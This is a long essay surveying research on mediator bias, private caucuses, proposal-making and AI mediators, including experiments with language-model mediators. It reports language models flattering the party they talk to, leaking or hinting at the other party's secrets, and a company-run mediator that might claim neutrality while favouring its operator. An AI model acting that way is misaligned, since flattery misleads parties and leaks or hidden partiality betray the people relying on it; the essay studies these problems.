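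Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on. One reason could be that states with a stake in the conflict have a motive to get involved. Biased mediators would then come forward more often than impartial ones, and if they were also less effective, researchers would observe worse mediation than the parties could have had.

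This argument depends on biased mediators being less effective, which is the point in dispute. Beber's support for that claim is qualitative, and he says it suggests only that the claim is plausible. The argument is a good reason to doubt simple comparisons of success rates, but it is not enough to overturn Svensson's findings on civil wars.

In *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, Carnevale and Choi draw on laboratory research, which can avoid selection effects. They conclude that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly.

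### What counts as bias, and what counts as success

Even with perfect data on who mediated, researchers could still disagree about who was biased. China mediated between the United States and North Korea over North Korea's nuclear weapons. Crescenzi and colleagues put China's annual trade at more than $2 billion with North Korea and more than $300 billion with the United States, so by volume of trade it was far closer to the United States. But China was also North Korea's largest trading partner and had a history of supporting it militarily. Researchers could therefore code China as biased towards either country.

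Lee distinguishes neutrality, which means having no relevant ties to the parties, from impartiality, which means not favouring either of them in practice. Figures on trade and alliances measure ties, but a mediator with close ties to one side can still treat both fairly. When a study finds that "biased" mediators succeed, some of those mediators may therefore have been impartial.

Biased and unbiased mediators also tend to do different jobs. In *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms*, Gent and Shannon (2011) studied river, maritime and territorial claims and found that unbiased third parties were more effective. Biased ones were less likely to arbitrate, more often gave only mild help, such as providing a channel for talks, and dealt with fewer issues at a time. Gent and Shannon attribute the advantage of unbiased third parties to the techniques disputants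 use them for.

Their finding is therefore compatible with Svensson's. States may want an unbiased third party when its decision will bind them, but accept a biased one when they can still refuse its proposal. The same would apply to AI. A company-run system that decides refund claims needs to be impartial, but one that only proposes refunds may not.

A mediator's apparent success also depends on what a study measures. A mediator who gets a quick signature on a vague text looks successful if the study counts agreements, but not if it examines their terms. Svensson's two studies used these two measures, and Menninga also measured whether the fighting stopped. Settlement rates on a dispute platform measure only whether the parties reached an agreement.

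### Where an AI mediator's partiality could come from

An AI mediator has no army or alliances, but it can still favour one side. The possible reasons need different remedies. The following account is an inference from how these systems are built and sold, and it doesn't show how often they favour one side.

The company that pays for a system usually controls its instructions. A retailer could tell its mediator to offer store credit before mentioning a refund. This arrangement is the closest equivalent to a state mediating its ally's dispute. A customer who knows that the retailer runs the system can expect it to favor the retailer and allow for that, but she can't tell how large the bias is because she can't see the instructions. Splitting the fee between the parties would not fully solve the problem, because the retailer may bring the system's vendor thousands of disputes and the customer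 only one.

Training data can give a model a preference that nobody intended. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a review of AI in public deliberation, Sharoff (2026) warns that language models amplify the most frequent patterns in their data. He also describes how institutions take formal language more seriously and may disregard people who don't write that way. A model that learned this pattern might give more weight to a landlord's polished letter than to a tenant's angry message about the same leak.

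Language models could also reduce this disadvantage. Sharoff suggests using them to turn a personal story into a structured argument and describes a European project, iDem, that trains models to simplify official texts. The project found that at least 92% of the sentences it assessed from European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.

But helping the weaker party can look like bias. Svensson argues that Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' peace organisation while mediating in Sri Lanka because the process needed it. People came to see Norway as favouring the rebels. If an AI mediator rewrote only the tenant's messages, the landlord could likewise see it as favouring the tenant. Offering both parties the same help, and telling them so, would be easier to defend.

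Sharoff also mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is speaking. This partiality is unusual because it can favour each side in turn when the mediator meets them separately. Suppose a customer is suing a builder for 10,000 and has a 50% chance of winning. Going to court would cost each of them 1,000. The customer expects to gain 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 from a trial, and the builder expects to lose 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000. Any settlement between 4,000 and 6,000 is therefore better for both than a trial.

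Suppose the mediator agrees a little too readily with each of them in private, and the customer comes to think her chance is 65% while the builder thinks it is 35%. She now wants at least 5,500 and he will pay no more than 4,500, so there is no bargaining zone. In this example, the zone disappears whenever her estimate exceeds his by more than 20 percentage points. An audit that checked only whether customers or builders did better on average could miss this problem.

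Changing one feature of a dispute at a time would help tell these causes apart. If the outcome changes when the paying company switches sides, the instructions are a likely cause. If it changes when someone rewrites a party's message in formal English without altering the facts, the model is responding to style. If the model's estimate of the same case depends on which party asks for it, it is giving people the answers they want.

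### Whether people will accept an AI mediator

An impartial system is of little use if people won't take part. Sharoff describes a survey experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch that identified an "AI penalty" among 1,850 people in Germany. Participants were less willing to join a public deliberation if AI facilitated it, and those already sceptical of AI were the most reluctant.

The participants were responding to the idea of AI facilitation, not to any actual output. In the Habermas Machine trials, people read real statements and preferred the AI's to those of human mediators. People may therefore dislike the prospect of an AI mediator but still like what it writes, if they are willing to read it.

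The German result also suggests that AI mediation will have its own selection effect. If sceptics stay away from a voluntary service, its satisfaction ratings will come mostly from people who were already comfortable with AI. A court that made the same service compulsory should expect lower ratings, and might see more people refuse to settle, even if the system treated them exactly as it treated the volunteers. However, the German result comes from public deliberation, and people who would rather not discuss politics with a machine may be happy to let one help with a dispute over money, such as a refund.

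### Known and hidden partiality

Research on wars and border disputes offers some evidence that biased mediators can help, but only where the parties could know about the bias. The sources of bias, such as trade, alliances and past military support, are mostly public record. The explanations for why bias helps also depend on the parties knowing about it. For example, Egypt accepted Kissinger because it knew he had influence over Israel.

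Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, says that bias can help if the mediator delivers the agreement of the side it favours, deals with the parties in a trustworthy way and communicates reliably. By this standard, a retailer's own AI mediator could be useful to a customer if it discloses whom it works for and has authority to commit the retailer to a refund. The retailer may also accept that a claim is genuine more readily from its own system than from the customer. If staff can later cancel whatever the system agrees, the mediator is still biased but can't deliver the retailer's agreement.

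This research offers no comparable support for a system that calls itself neutral while favouring the company that pays for it. The customer would follow its advice without allowing for its bias.

Small distortions are the hardest to prevent. Crescenzi and colleagues extended Kydd's model by adding a penalty for lying, equal to the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the lie. If the chance of being caught is high enough, even a mediator who wants only peace will tell the truth. But the penalty for a small lie is small, so deterring it requires a higher chance of detection. An AI mediator that shaded every estimate slightly in one party's favour would be an example.

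Studies of real mediations provide only weak evidence that scrutiny keeps mediators honest. Crescenzi and colleagues expected democracies, where journalists can expose a lie, to mediate more often and more successfully. The most democratic states were about twice as likely to mediate as the least democratic. That effect was no longer significant when they left out the United States, which had carried out about a third of the mediations.

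The terms of a settlement need close examination even when the mediator is openly biased. Mediators friendly to governments brought more amnesties for the government side, and a company's AI mediator might similarly bring more settlements in which the customer gives up the right to sue or to post a review. Neither a high settlement rate nor a survey of customers who were glad to get their money back would reveal this.

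## Gathering secrets from each side and passing on what helps

Mediators get much of their information from the parties, often in a caucus, a private meeting with one side. But a party that would bluff to its opponent has the same reason to bluff to a mediator who repeats what the party says.

In the bicycle sale, the seller will accept 60, and the buyer's limit is either 80 or 120. If the mediator tells the seller the buyer's limit, a buyer who admits hers is 120 will be asked to pay 120. If she says 80 instead, the seller will ask for 80 and she will save 40. Every buyer therefore says 80, and the seller learns nothing. If the mediator promised to keep her answer secret, she could safely tell the truth, but the seller would still learn nothing.

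### When a go-between adds nothing

Fey and Ramsay proved that this problem is general. In their example, one country does not know whether war would cost its opponent 0.1 or 0.5 of the value of the disputed territory. The country does best by making a demand that only a high-cost opponent would accept, which leads to war half the time. Neither direct talks nor a go-between reduces that risk, because an opponent with high costs claims to have low ones in both cases.

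The theorem allows for any number of meetings, public or private, and for a mediator with any sympathies. Such a mediator can bring about only outcomes that the parties could have reached by talking to each other, provided that four conditions hold. The parties' secrets concern only their own costs or preferences. The mediator knows only what they tell it. It can't change the rules of the bargaining or what the parties stand to gain or lose. Either party can refuse a settlement that is worse for it than fighting.

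The proof shows how the parties could do the mediator's job themselves. Suppose the mediator would pick between two settlements at random, with odds that depend on what it has heard. The parties can instead tell each other their costs, and each name a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part, and use the remainder to pick the settlement. Neither can rig the result as long as the other chooses at random, and both walk out if either departs from the plan. Real people are unlikely to manage all this, so a mediator might still help them find a settlement that was already available.

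Fey and Ramsay tested the theorem by reanalysing data on 688 crises, separating simple go-betweens from third parties who arbitrated or got negotiations started. Only the second group had a statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended. The estimated effect was 0.39 (standard error 0.46) for go-betweens and 0.68 (standard error 0.33) for the others. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether go-betweens have no effect or are as effective as the others.

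Fey and Ramsay also cite an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students negotiated over a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Only mediators who could offer rewards and punishments improved the students' results. But agreements were more common with a mediator than without one, even when the mediator couldn't offer these, which suggests that mediators help people reach deals they could in theory have found alone.

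The theorem also leaves out disputes in which the parties can't talk directly. Fey and Ramsay give the example of the Oslo accords, where Norway provided cover for secret talks that the Israeli government could not easily have held in public. An AI system could similarly help a divorced couple who no longer speak. The theorem would not apply to a sales platform with records of thousands of earlier sales either, because the platform has information of its own.

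### Keeping a strong party unsure

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) describes a kind of dispute in which private meetings do help. Each party's strength is secret, and the mediator follows a rule fixed in advance, like the one in Salamanca's example of the homeowner and the builder. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) works out the best rule for a numerical case that could describe a lawsuit between two former business partners.

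The partners dispute 100, and a trial would use up 30 of it. Each knows whether her own evidence is strong or weak, and strong and weak evidence are equally likely. Strong evidence beats weak evidence and wins the remaining 70. If both have strong evidence or both have weak, each can expect 35. A partner with strong evidence would refuse an equal split of 50 each, because a trial brings her 70 half the time and 35 half the time, an average of 52.5.

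The mediator asks each partner in private how strong her evidence is, and then applies this rule:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong partner five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise quits, so that the case goes to trial |

If both partners are honest and accept the proposals, a trial happens only when both are strong and the mediator quits, which is 25% × 50% = 12.5% of the time.

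A weak partner gains nothing by lying. If she is honest, she gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If she claims to be strong, she also averages 43.75 overall. She averages 62.5 against a weak opponent but only 25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator quits and she loses in court.

A strong partner has no reason to refuse the proposals. If the mediator proposes 70 for her, she can tell that her opponent is weak, but a trial would bring her no more than 70. If the mediator proposes 50, the chance that her opponent is strong is 4/7, so a trial would bring her 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, the same as accepting.

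An arbitrator could do no better, even though its decisions are binding. At best, it would award a strong partner 62.5 against a weak one, and it would still have to let half the disputes between strong partners go to trial. A strong partner would rather have a trial than accept 62.5, and the mediator can't impose that award. It therefore proposes 70 on some occasions and 50 on others, which gives her the same average.

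Open talks would do worse. A partner who admitted her weakness directly to a strong opponent would always get 30, so she would be more tempted to lie. To deter her, talks between two partners who both claimed to be strong would have to fail 80% of the time, and the overall risk of a trial would rise to 20%. (Hörner and colleagues proved the advantage of private meetings only over short exchanges of messages.)

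The mediator must also be willing to quit. If it always proposed 50–50 to two strong partners, a weak partner could average 56.25 by lying, so nobody would admit to having weak evidence. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may be no more effective than direct talks. Training an AI system to maximise settlements would make that commitment hard to keep.

This result is compatible with Fey and Ramsay's because the secrets differ in kind. A country that knows its own costs and its chance of winning knows what war is worth to it, whatever it learns about its opponent's costs. A partner with strong evidence can't tell whether a trial will bring her 70 or 35 without knowing what evidence her opponent has, so keeping her unsure can change her decision. The partners couldn't replace the mediator with their own lottery, because they would first have to reveal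 their evidence, and the strong one would then refuse 50.

This suggests that private conversations with an AI mediator will help more when the parties are hiding facts about the merits of the case, such as a damaging email, than when they are hiding how much they would pay.

### What happened when people used the rule

Casella and colleagues tried the rule on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs divided 100 units on the same terms as the business partners. In some rounds, the two players sent each other messages before making demands. In others, they reported privately to a computer that followed the best rule, and the rule stayed on a screen everyone could see. In a third kind of round, another participant mediated without a fixed rule. Strong and weak players were equally likely in half the sessions, while only a third of players were strong in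 the rest.

| Share of players who were strong | Whom players told about their strength | Weak players who admitted it | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Each other | 31% | 57% |
| Half | Human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| Half | Computer | 57% | 55% |
| One third | Each other | 30% | 49% |
| One third | Human mediator | 49% | 40% |
| One third | Computer | 64% | 46% |

Weak players were much more honest with the computer than with each other, as the theory predicts. But pairs did not reach agreement more often. If everyone had been honest and had accepted the computer's proposals, 87.5% of pairs would have agreed when half the players were strong, and 77.8% when a third were.

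Where half the players were strong, the trouble came partly from weak players claiming to be strong, which made the computer quit more often. Strong players who had told the truth also rejected more than a third of the proposals of 50.

Those refusals made sense. Fighting and accepting 50 are worth the same to a strong player only if everyone is honest. If one weak player in ten lies, a strong player who is offered 50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting is worth about 50.3. The gain is tiny, but a strong player who wants as much money as possible will always refuse 50. If all strong players do that, the agreement rate falls from 87.5% to about 53%. Even complete honesty doesn't guarantee agreement. If a strong player expects other strong players to refuse 50, her own acceptance matters only when her opponent is weak, and then she would do better to fight.

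Where only a third of players were strong, the best rule never leaves a strong player unsure what her opponent reported, and players still gain nothing by refusing a proposal if there is a little lying. Even so, the computer brought no more agreements than direct talks did. Some strong players said they were weak and then rejected what the computer proposed. They lost nothing by doing this, since they could win 70 from a weak opponent by fighting, but it prevented deals that honest reports would have produced.

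In theory, a designer could accept a lower agreement rate in return for a rule that holds up better when some players lie. Where half the players are strong, the best rule that lets each player know what the other reported would produce agreement 80% of the time if everyone were honest. Under that rule, a strong player who expected other strong players to accept 50 would do better to accept it too, unless more than three in four weak players were lying. Casella and colleagues suggest building in some such slack, but they did not test a rule with it.

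The participants who acted as mediators were reluctant to quit, even though the researchers paid them twice as much for quitting as for making a proposal that a player rejected. Where half the players were strong, the mediators quit 36% of the time when both players claimed to be strong, while the computer's rule was to quit 50% of the time. Software can quit as often as the rule requires, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that the agreement rate will then come close to the theoretical one.

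### What a language model can learn in private

Players in the experiment could tell the computer only that they were strong or weak, or stay silent. A language model can hold an ordinary conversation and find out what a party cares about, which could greatly improve the deals it proposes. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), AI mediators proposed trades between two AI agents. When the mediators had full information about what each side valued, the trades came close to the largest possible joint gain. When the mediators had little or only coarse information, the agents did better by negotiating directly. But the researchers gave the mediators this information, so the mediators didn't have to get it from parties with a reason to lie.

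In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied the private conversation itself. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, prepares one party for a mediation. One part talks to the party, a second estimates the party's priorities and attitudes, a third checks each reply before the party sees it, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator.

In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional flatmates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. McLaughlin had found no such comparison in earlier research. Both groups ended with more trust in the mediator and more confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone. The AI inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61, which was 36% lower than the human mediators'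 0.95.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. This suggests the AI made students less flexible, which would defeat the purpose of preparing them. The checking module rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each affirming reply looked harmless on its own.

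For the second experiment, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how the flatmates might see things. They also gave the checking module stricter criteria. Affirmation fell to 16.8%. The students' trust in the AI still rose, but by less, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, this is only weak evidence that people trust a mediator less when it flatters them less.

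None of the students went on to negotiate, so we don't know whether the AI's better estimates would have led to better agreements. The students also had nothing to gain by misleading the mediator. A language model can apparently work out what a willing person cares about, but that is much easier than getting the truth from somebody with a reason to bluff.

### Whether language models keep one party's secrets from the other

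People will be honest in a caucus only if they expect the mediator to keep their secrets. Suppose a partner with weak evidence thinks a strong opponent has a 10% chance of finding out what she told the mediator. An opponent who knows she is weak will refuse 50 and go to trial. By the same arithmetic as before, her average from being honest falls from 43.75 to about 42.8, so she does better by claiming to be strong.

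Researchers have measured leak rates well above that, although mostly in assistants and negotiating agents rather than mediators. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested AI agents that negotiated while holding private information. Without being told which facts were sensitive, GPT-4, now an old model, fully disclosed 11.0% of the private items and partly disclosed or hinted at 48.8%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a leakage rate of roughly 40% when agents summarised meetings between several parties, even though they had been told to protect private information.

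In mediation, a hint can do as much damage as a full disclosure. The strong partner in the lawsuit is equally willing to accept 50 or go to trial, so any sign that her opponent is weak would make her refuse.

One cause of leaks is that developers train most models to serve a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants to several simulated users, each with a private session. Privacy violations increased as the conversations went on. The models received everybody's messages under a single "user" role, with text labels showing who wrote what, so they had to keep track of who was allowed to know each fact. The privacy task was to guard information such as a salary database, with a simple rule about who may see it. A mediator has a harder job, because it must use secrets to shape its proposals without revealing them.

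*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) attributes models' failure to protect absent people to the kind of training that also produces sycophancy, because it makes models defer to the person in the conversation. In a caucus, an AI mediator is always talking to one party while holding the absent party's secrets.

An AI mediator may reveal a secret without the other party asking for it. In the failures that *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes, an agent making a legitimate request added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. A mediator might do the same when it asks a tenant for a quick answer and explains why the landlord wants one. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also found that even when a model correctly refuses to disclose a secret, its ordinary replies carry some information about it.

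### Separate conversations and a shared operator

The safest approach is to keep one party's secrets out of the model that talks to the other. A platform could do this by giving each party a separate copy of the model with no access to the other conversation. Bergen and Kraus's system works this way, since it deals with only one party. They acknowledge that it can't spot trades that depend on knowing what the other side wants.

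A human mediator or a fixed program could then combine the two sides' answers. The program, like the one suggested earlier for the bicycle sale, would receive only an entry such as "strong" or "weak" from each conversation and return a proposal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a fixed format reduces leaks of confidential information compared with free text, but doesn't eliminate them. Separate copies may also share a server, and *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes how to check for leaks there by planting a random identifier in one user's session and looking for it in another user's replies.

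Outsiders can audit a fixed program more thoroughly than they could a human mediator, by running it thousands of times on invented reports and checking that it quits half the time when both sides claim to be strong.

But an audit of the rule doesn't show who can read the reports. The company that operates the system can usually see both conversations and may keep logs of them long after the dispute ends. The risk is greatest when the operator is also a party to the dispute. If a retailer runs the mediator, a customer who tells it in confidence that she would accept half her money back may also be telling the retailer.

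Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the operator. A negotiation protocol in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) splits each party's private information between two servers, so that neither can read it alone. For example, the bicycle buyer could split her limit of 80 into 53 and 27, and the seller could split his limit of 60 into 91 and −31. The first server subtracts 91 from 53 and gets −38, and the second subtracts −31 from 27 and gets 58. Together these make 20, so a deal is possible, although neither server has seen a limit. (This simple version also reveals the size of the gap, which a practical system would need to hide.)

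If the two servers pool their data, they can recover everything, so the method offers little protection when one company controls both. It also works on numbers, whereas an ordinary chatbot has to read a party's messages to reply. Customers who understand this will tell a retailer's AI mediator only what they would tell the retailer, so the mediator will have no secrets to work with.

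## Proposing terms in a dispute between two people

A tenant wants her deposit back, but the landlord says she ruined the carpet. After hearing them both, a mediator can ask what solutions they would suggest, which researchers call "eliciting." The mediator can also propose a solution, such as the landlord returning two-thirds of the deposit and writing the tenant a good reference. Researchers call this "offering."

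One advantage of eliciting terms is that the parties know things the mediator doesn't. The landlord, for example, may have been planning to replace the carpet anyway. People may also be more willing to live with a deal they worked out themselves, and many mediators think the parties' control over the outcome is the whole point of mediation.

Offering terms is a kind of formulation, so it can help people who can't see a good trade or who see one but don't dare to suggest it. The tenant may not want to mention two-thirds first, because the landlord would treat it as her opening position.

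### What mediators did in Maryland's small-claims courts

*What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), a study Lorig Charkoudian led for Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts, used observers to record what mediators did. Many other studies of mediation rely on mediators' own accounts. The observers sat in on 116 cases in which people who had come to court for a trial first tried to settle with a mediator's help. Most were contract disputes. Sessions lasted 53 minutes on average, and 57 cases (49%) ended in agreement.

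The observers classified what the mediator said and did. Charkoudian then found three sets of behaviours that tended to occur together. Eliciting meant asking the parties for solutions, summarising their ideas and asking how those would work. Offering meant giving opinions and promoting the mediator's own solutions. Reflecting meant putting the parties' feelings and underlying interests into words. The observers also timed how long the parties spent in caucus.

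The researchers surveyed 269 people before and after the sessions and reached 114 of them by phone about four months later. After a year, they checked court records to see whether anyone had gone back to court to have an outcome enforced. The analysis adjusted for differences between cases, such as whether anyone had called the police during the dispute.

| Where the mediator did more of this | Agreement that day | Parties' views months later | Return to court within a year |
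|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | More likely | More had changed their approach to conflict | Less likely |
| Offering | No significant link | Less satisfied, and fewer had changed their approach | No significant link |
| Reflecting | No significant link | No significant link | No significant link |
| Time in caucus | No significant link | Less confident that they could talk and make a difference | More likely |

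The link between eliciting and agreement comes partly from how eliciting was coded, so the result is weaker evidence for eliciting than it appears. Summarising solutions counted most towards a mediator's eliciting score, and the observers' definition of it included summarising what the parties had agreed and handing them a written agreement. A mediator can do those things only when the talks are succeeding.

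The lack of a link between offering terms and reaching agreement is also only weak evidence that offering terms has no effect. The published figures are consistent with anything from offering terms cutting the odds of a better result by more than half to doubling them.

The coding problem doesn't affect the finding that people were less satisfied months later, but that finding isn't specifically about proposals. The offering score used in that analysis also included legal assessments, such as predictions of what the judge would do, and gave the most weight to opinions. Observers used a very broad category for opinions, which even included mediators' stories about themselves. So a mediator could have left a tenant dissatisfied by telling her that her case was weak, without proposing anything. Mediators may also offer more when the parties have no ideas of their own, and those parties might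 have been less satisfied anyway.

The caucus result matters for any platform that talks to each party separately. An extra tenth of the session in caucus was associated with roughly 80% higher odds of a return to court. Parties who spent longer in caucus were also more likely to say that the mediator had pressured them. No Maryland session spent more than 71% of its time in caucus, whereas a chatbot that never brings the parties together would spend the entire session in caucus.

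Reaching an agreement seems to have value in itself. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, in *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, compared small-claims litigants who tried mediation or a similar process with others who went straight to trial. Cases that settled were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. If proposing terms does produce more settlements, a mediator who refuses on principle to propose them gives up some of that benefit.

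### What 47 studies found about offering and eliciting

The Maryland research is one study with a small sample. The American Bar Association's task force on mediator techniques reviewed 47 studies, and the *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* (Wissler, 2018) gives a count of the effects those studies reported.

| What the mediator did | Outcome | Worse | No effect | Better |
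|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered suggestions, evaluations or opinions | Settlement | 2 | 21 | 19 |
| | Parties' views and relationship | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Elicited the parties' solutions | Settlement | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| | Parties' views and relationship | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Pressed or directed the parties | Settlement | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| | Parties' views and relationship | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Proposing terms often increased settlement and very rarely reduced it. It was as likely to worsen as to improve how the parties felt about the process and each other. That fits the Maryland study's finding about satisfaction, although that study alone would have made the effect on settlement look worse than it is.

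Eliciting has no recorded harms, but there are only five studies of its effect on settlement, compared with 25 for offering. The task force gave every study equal weight, regardless of how well it was designed. All the studies were of in-person mediation.

The timing of a proposal also seems to matter. Private meetings before the mediation increased settlement when mediators used them to build trust, but had no effect or a harmful one when mediators used them to win acceptance for a proposal. An AI that prepares each party in private, like Bergen and Kraus's system, would probably do better to save its proposals for later.

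### Computer mediators before language models

Software has helped people look for trades since at least the 1990s. *Robots in the Middle*, by Tan, Westermann and colleagues, mentions ICANS, a 1993 system in which the parties entered their preferences and moved step by step towards an agreement. In 2004 Daniel Druckman and two colleagues published experiments with an electronic mediator. Later researchers cite these experiments as evidence that mediation can raise settlement rates and satisfaction.

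*Cultural contingencies of mediation* (Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a computer's proposals help on their own or need some force behind them. The study paired 55 American students with 55 Turkish students over a video link and gave each pair 28 minutes to settle a quarrel between two neighbours about noise, rubbish, parking, a patio and a basketball court. The neighbours differed in how much they cared about the patio and the court, so both could gain if each gave way on one.

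Some pairs had no mediator. Others received written proposals from a program that they believed was an experienced human mediator. The program had each neighbour's ranking of the issues, and it might send one of them a message that she could do well on the patio if she compromised on the basketball court. A third group had a directive version of the program, which made the same kind of proposals but could also threaten uncooperative players and take points away from them.

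Proposals alone did not significantly affect the quality of the agreements. The directive program helped pairs who distrusted each other or didn't want a mediator, but led to worse agreements among pairs who began with more trust and openness. It sent threats to only eight pairs and punished one, so knowing that it could punish them may have influenced the players more than anything it did.

The result for proposals is less discouraging than it sounds, because each group had only 18 or 19 pairs and Salmon and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect large effects. The program also used templated messages and could not explain why a trade was fair or respond to objections.

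Their data also show that pairs who received more proposals reached worse agreements, but this doesn't show that the proposals did harm. Struggling pairs took longer, and the program kept sending proposals for as long as they talked. Once the researchers accounted for the length of the negotiation and the players' gender, the link was no longer significant. The same misleading link could appear in the logs of a mediation platform.

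In 2020 Druckman and colleagues compared a robot, a computer screen and a person as mediators. Their comparison was about the mediator's form, which is a separate question from whether a mediator should propose terms.

### An AI mediator in an angry refund dispute

A language model can read the quarrel itself and word a proposal to fit it. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested how much this helps. They asked 164 people to play an online seller whose customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew. The customer says the seller sent the wrong jersey, and the seller says the customer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle four issues: the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone apologises.

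The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer. In earlier research with this scenario, talks had mostly broken down when a seller responded to a buyer's anger with more anger, but many human buyers never got angry. Using a model let Hale and Gratch produce more disputes that needed a mediator.

They randomly assigned each seller to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were members of the public with no special training. The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. A small model read each new message and scored the need to intervene from one to ten. If the score was above seven, a larger model wrote to the parties. The human and AI mediators had almost identical instructions, and both could see what the buyer and the seller cared about most.

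| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Opportunities at which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |
| Seller's negative emotion before and after a mediator's message | 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |

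The differences in impasse were not statistically significant, and the experiment was much too small to detect a difference of this size reliably. It therefore doesn't show that the AI prevented any impasses, or that the untrained people made impasse more likely.

The evidence about emotion is stronger. People tend to calm down a little after an outburst even if no one steps in, so a mediator who always steps in at the worst moment would seem to have calmed them. To control for this, Hale and Gratch marked the points in the unmediated disputes where the AI would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points.

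However, another language model judged the sellers' emotions from their messages. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings matched the model's moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The score for negative emotion combined all three. Practical proposals may also have changed what the sellers wrote about more than how they felt, since a seller who has to choose between two packages has less occasion to insult the buyer.

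The biggest difference was in the proposals. Human mediators tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, without suggesting how, while the AI proposed complete packages. In one message, it offered a choice of two. Under one, the buyer would apologise briefly and the seller would take down his review and give a 20% store credit. Under the other, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and both would post neutral updates.

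Such packages should help most when the two sides care about different things, and the results weakly support this. Hale and Gratch scored each outcome in points, based on how fully the parties got what they wanted, and counted an impasse as zero. The AI's advantage over the human mediators was larger when the parties' priorities differed more. This pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' points (p = 0.04), marginal for the two sides' combined points (p = 0.056), and not significant for the buyer's (p = 0.16).

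### Measuring how much two people could gain by trading

Integrative potential is how much both sides can gain by trading issues that they value differently. Hale and Gratch measured it from the parties' priorities. Each seller divided 100 points among the four issues before the dispute, and the buyer always had the same priorities. The table compares the buyer's priorities with those of the average seller and of an invented seller who cares mostly about his reputation.

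| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Seller worried about reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 10 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 10 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 70 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 | 10 |

The formula treats each column as a list of numbers and measures how far the lists differ:

integrative potential = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (|*b*| × |*s*|)

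Here *b* is the buyer's list and *s* the seller's. *b* · *s* is the sum of the products of the two numbers for each issue. For the average seller, that is 57 × 38.9 + 16 × 15.7 + 14 × 30.3 + 13 × 15.1 = 3,089. |*b*| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared numbers, which is 62.2, and |*s*|, calculated the same way, is 53.9. The fraction is 3,089 / (62.2 × 53.9), or about 0.92, so the integrative potential is 0.08, compared with 0.59 for the seller worried about his reputation. A score of 0 means that the two sides have the same priorities, and 1 means that they care about entirely different issues.

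Suppose the talks are stuck, with no refund and both reviews still online. A mediator suggests that the buyer take down her review in return for a partial or full refund.

| Proposal | Buyer | Average seller | Seller worried about reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, buyer's review removed | +43 | −8.6 | +60 |
| Partial refund, buyer's review removed | +14.5 | +10.9 | +65 |

The buyer gains 57 points from a full refund and loses 14 by removing her review, a net gain of 43. The seller worried about his reputation loses 10 points and gains 70. The average seller would be worse off, because he would lose 38.9 points from the refund and gain only 30.3 from the review's removal. He would benefit from a partial refund, which counts for half as many points. Even at a potential of 0.08 a trade is possible, but it is smaller and easier to get wrong. A mediator who suggested a full refund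 to every seller would give many of them bad advice.

A real mediator would have to ask the parties for their priorities, and they might bluff or not know. When the sellers ranked their priorities again afterwards, the new rankings matched the old ones only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). This is a reason for an AI mediator to ask about priorities during the conversation, because an AI that calculates a trade from a form may use priorities that the conversation has since changed.

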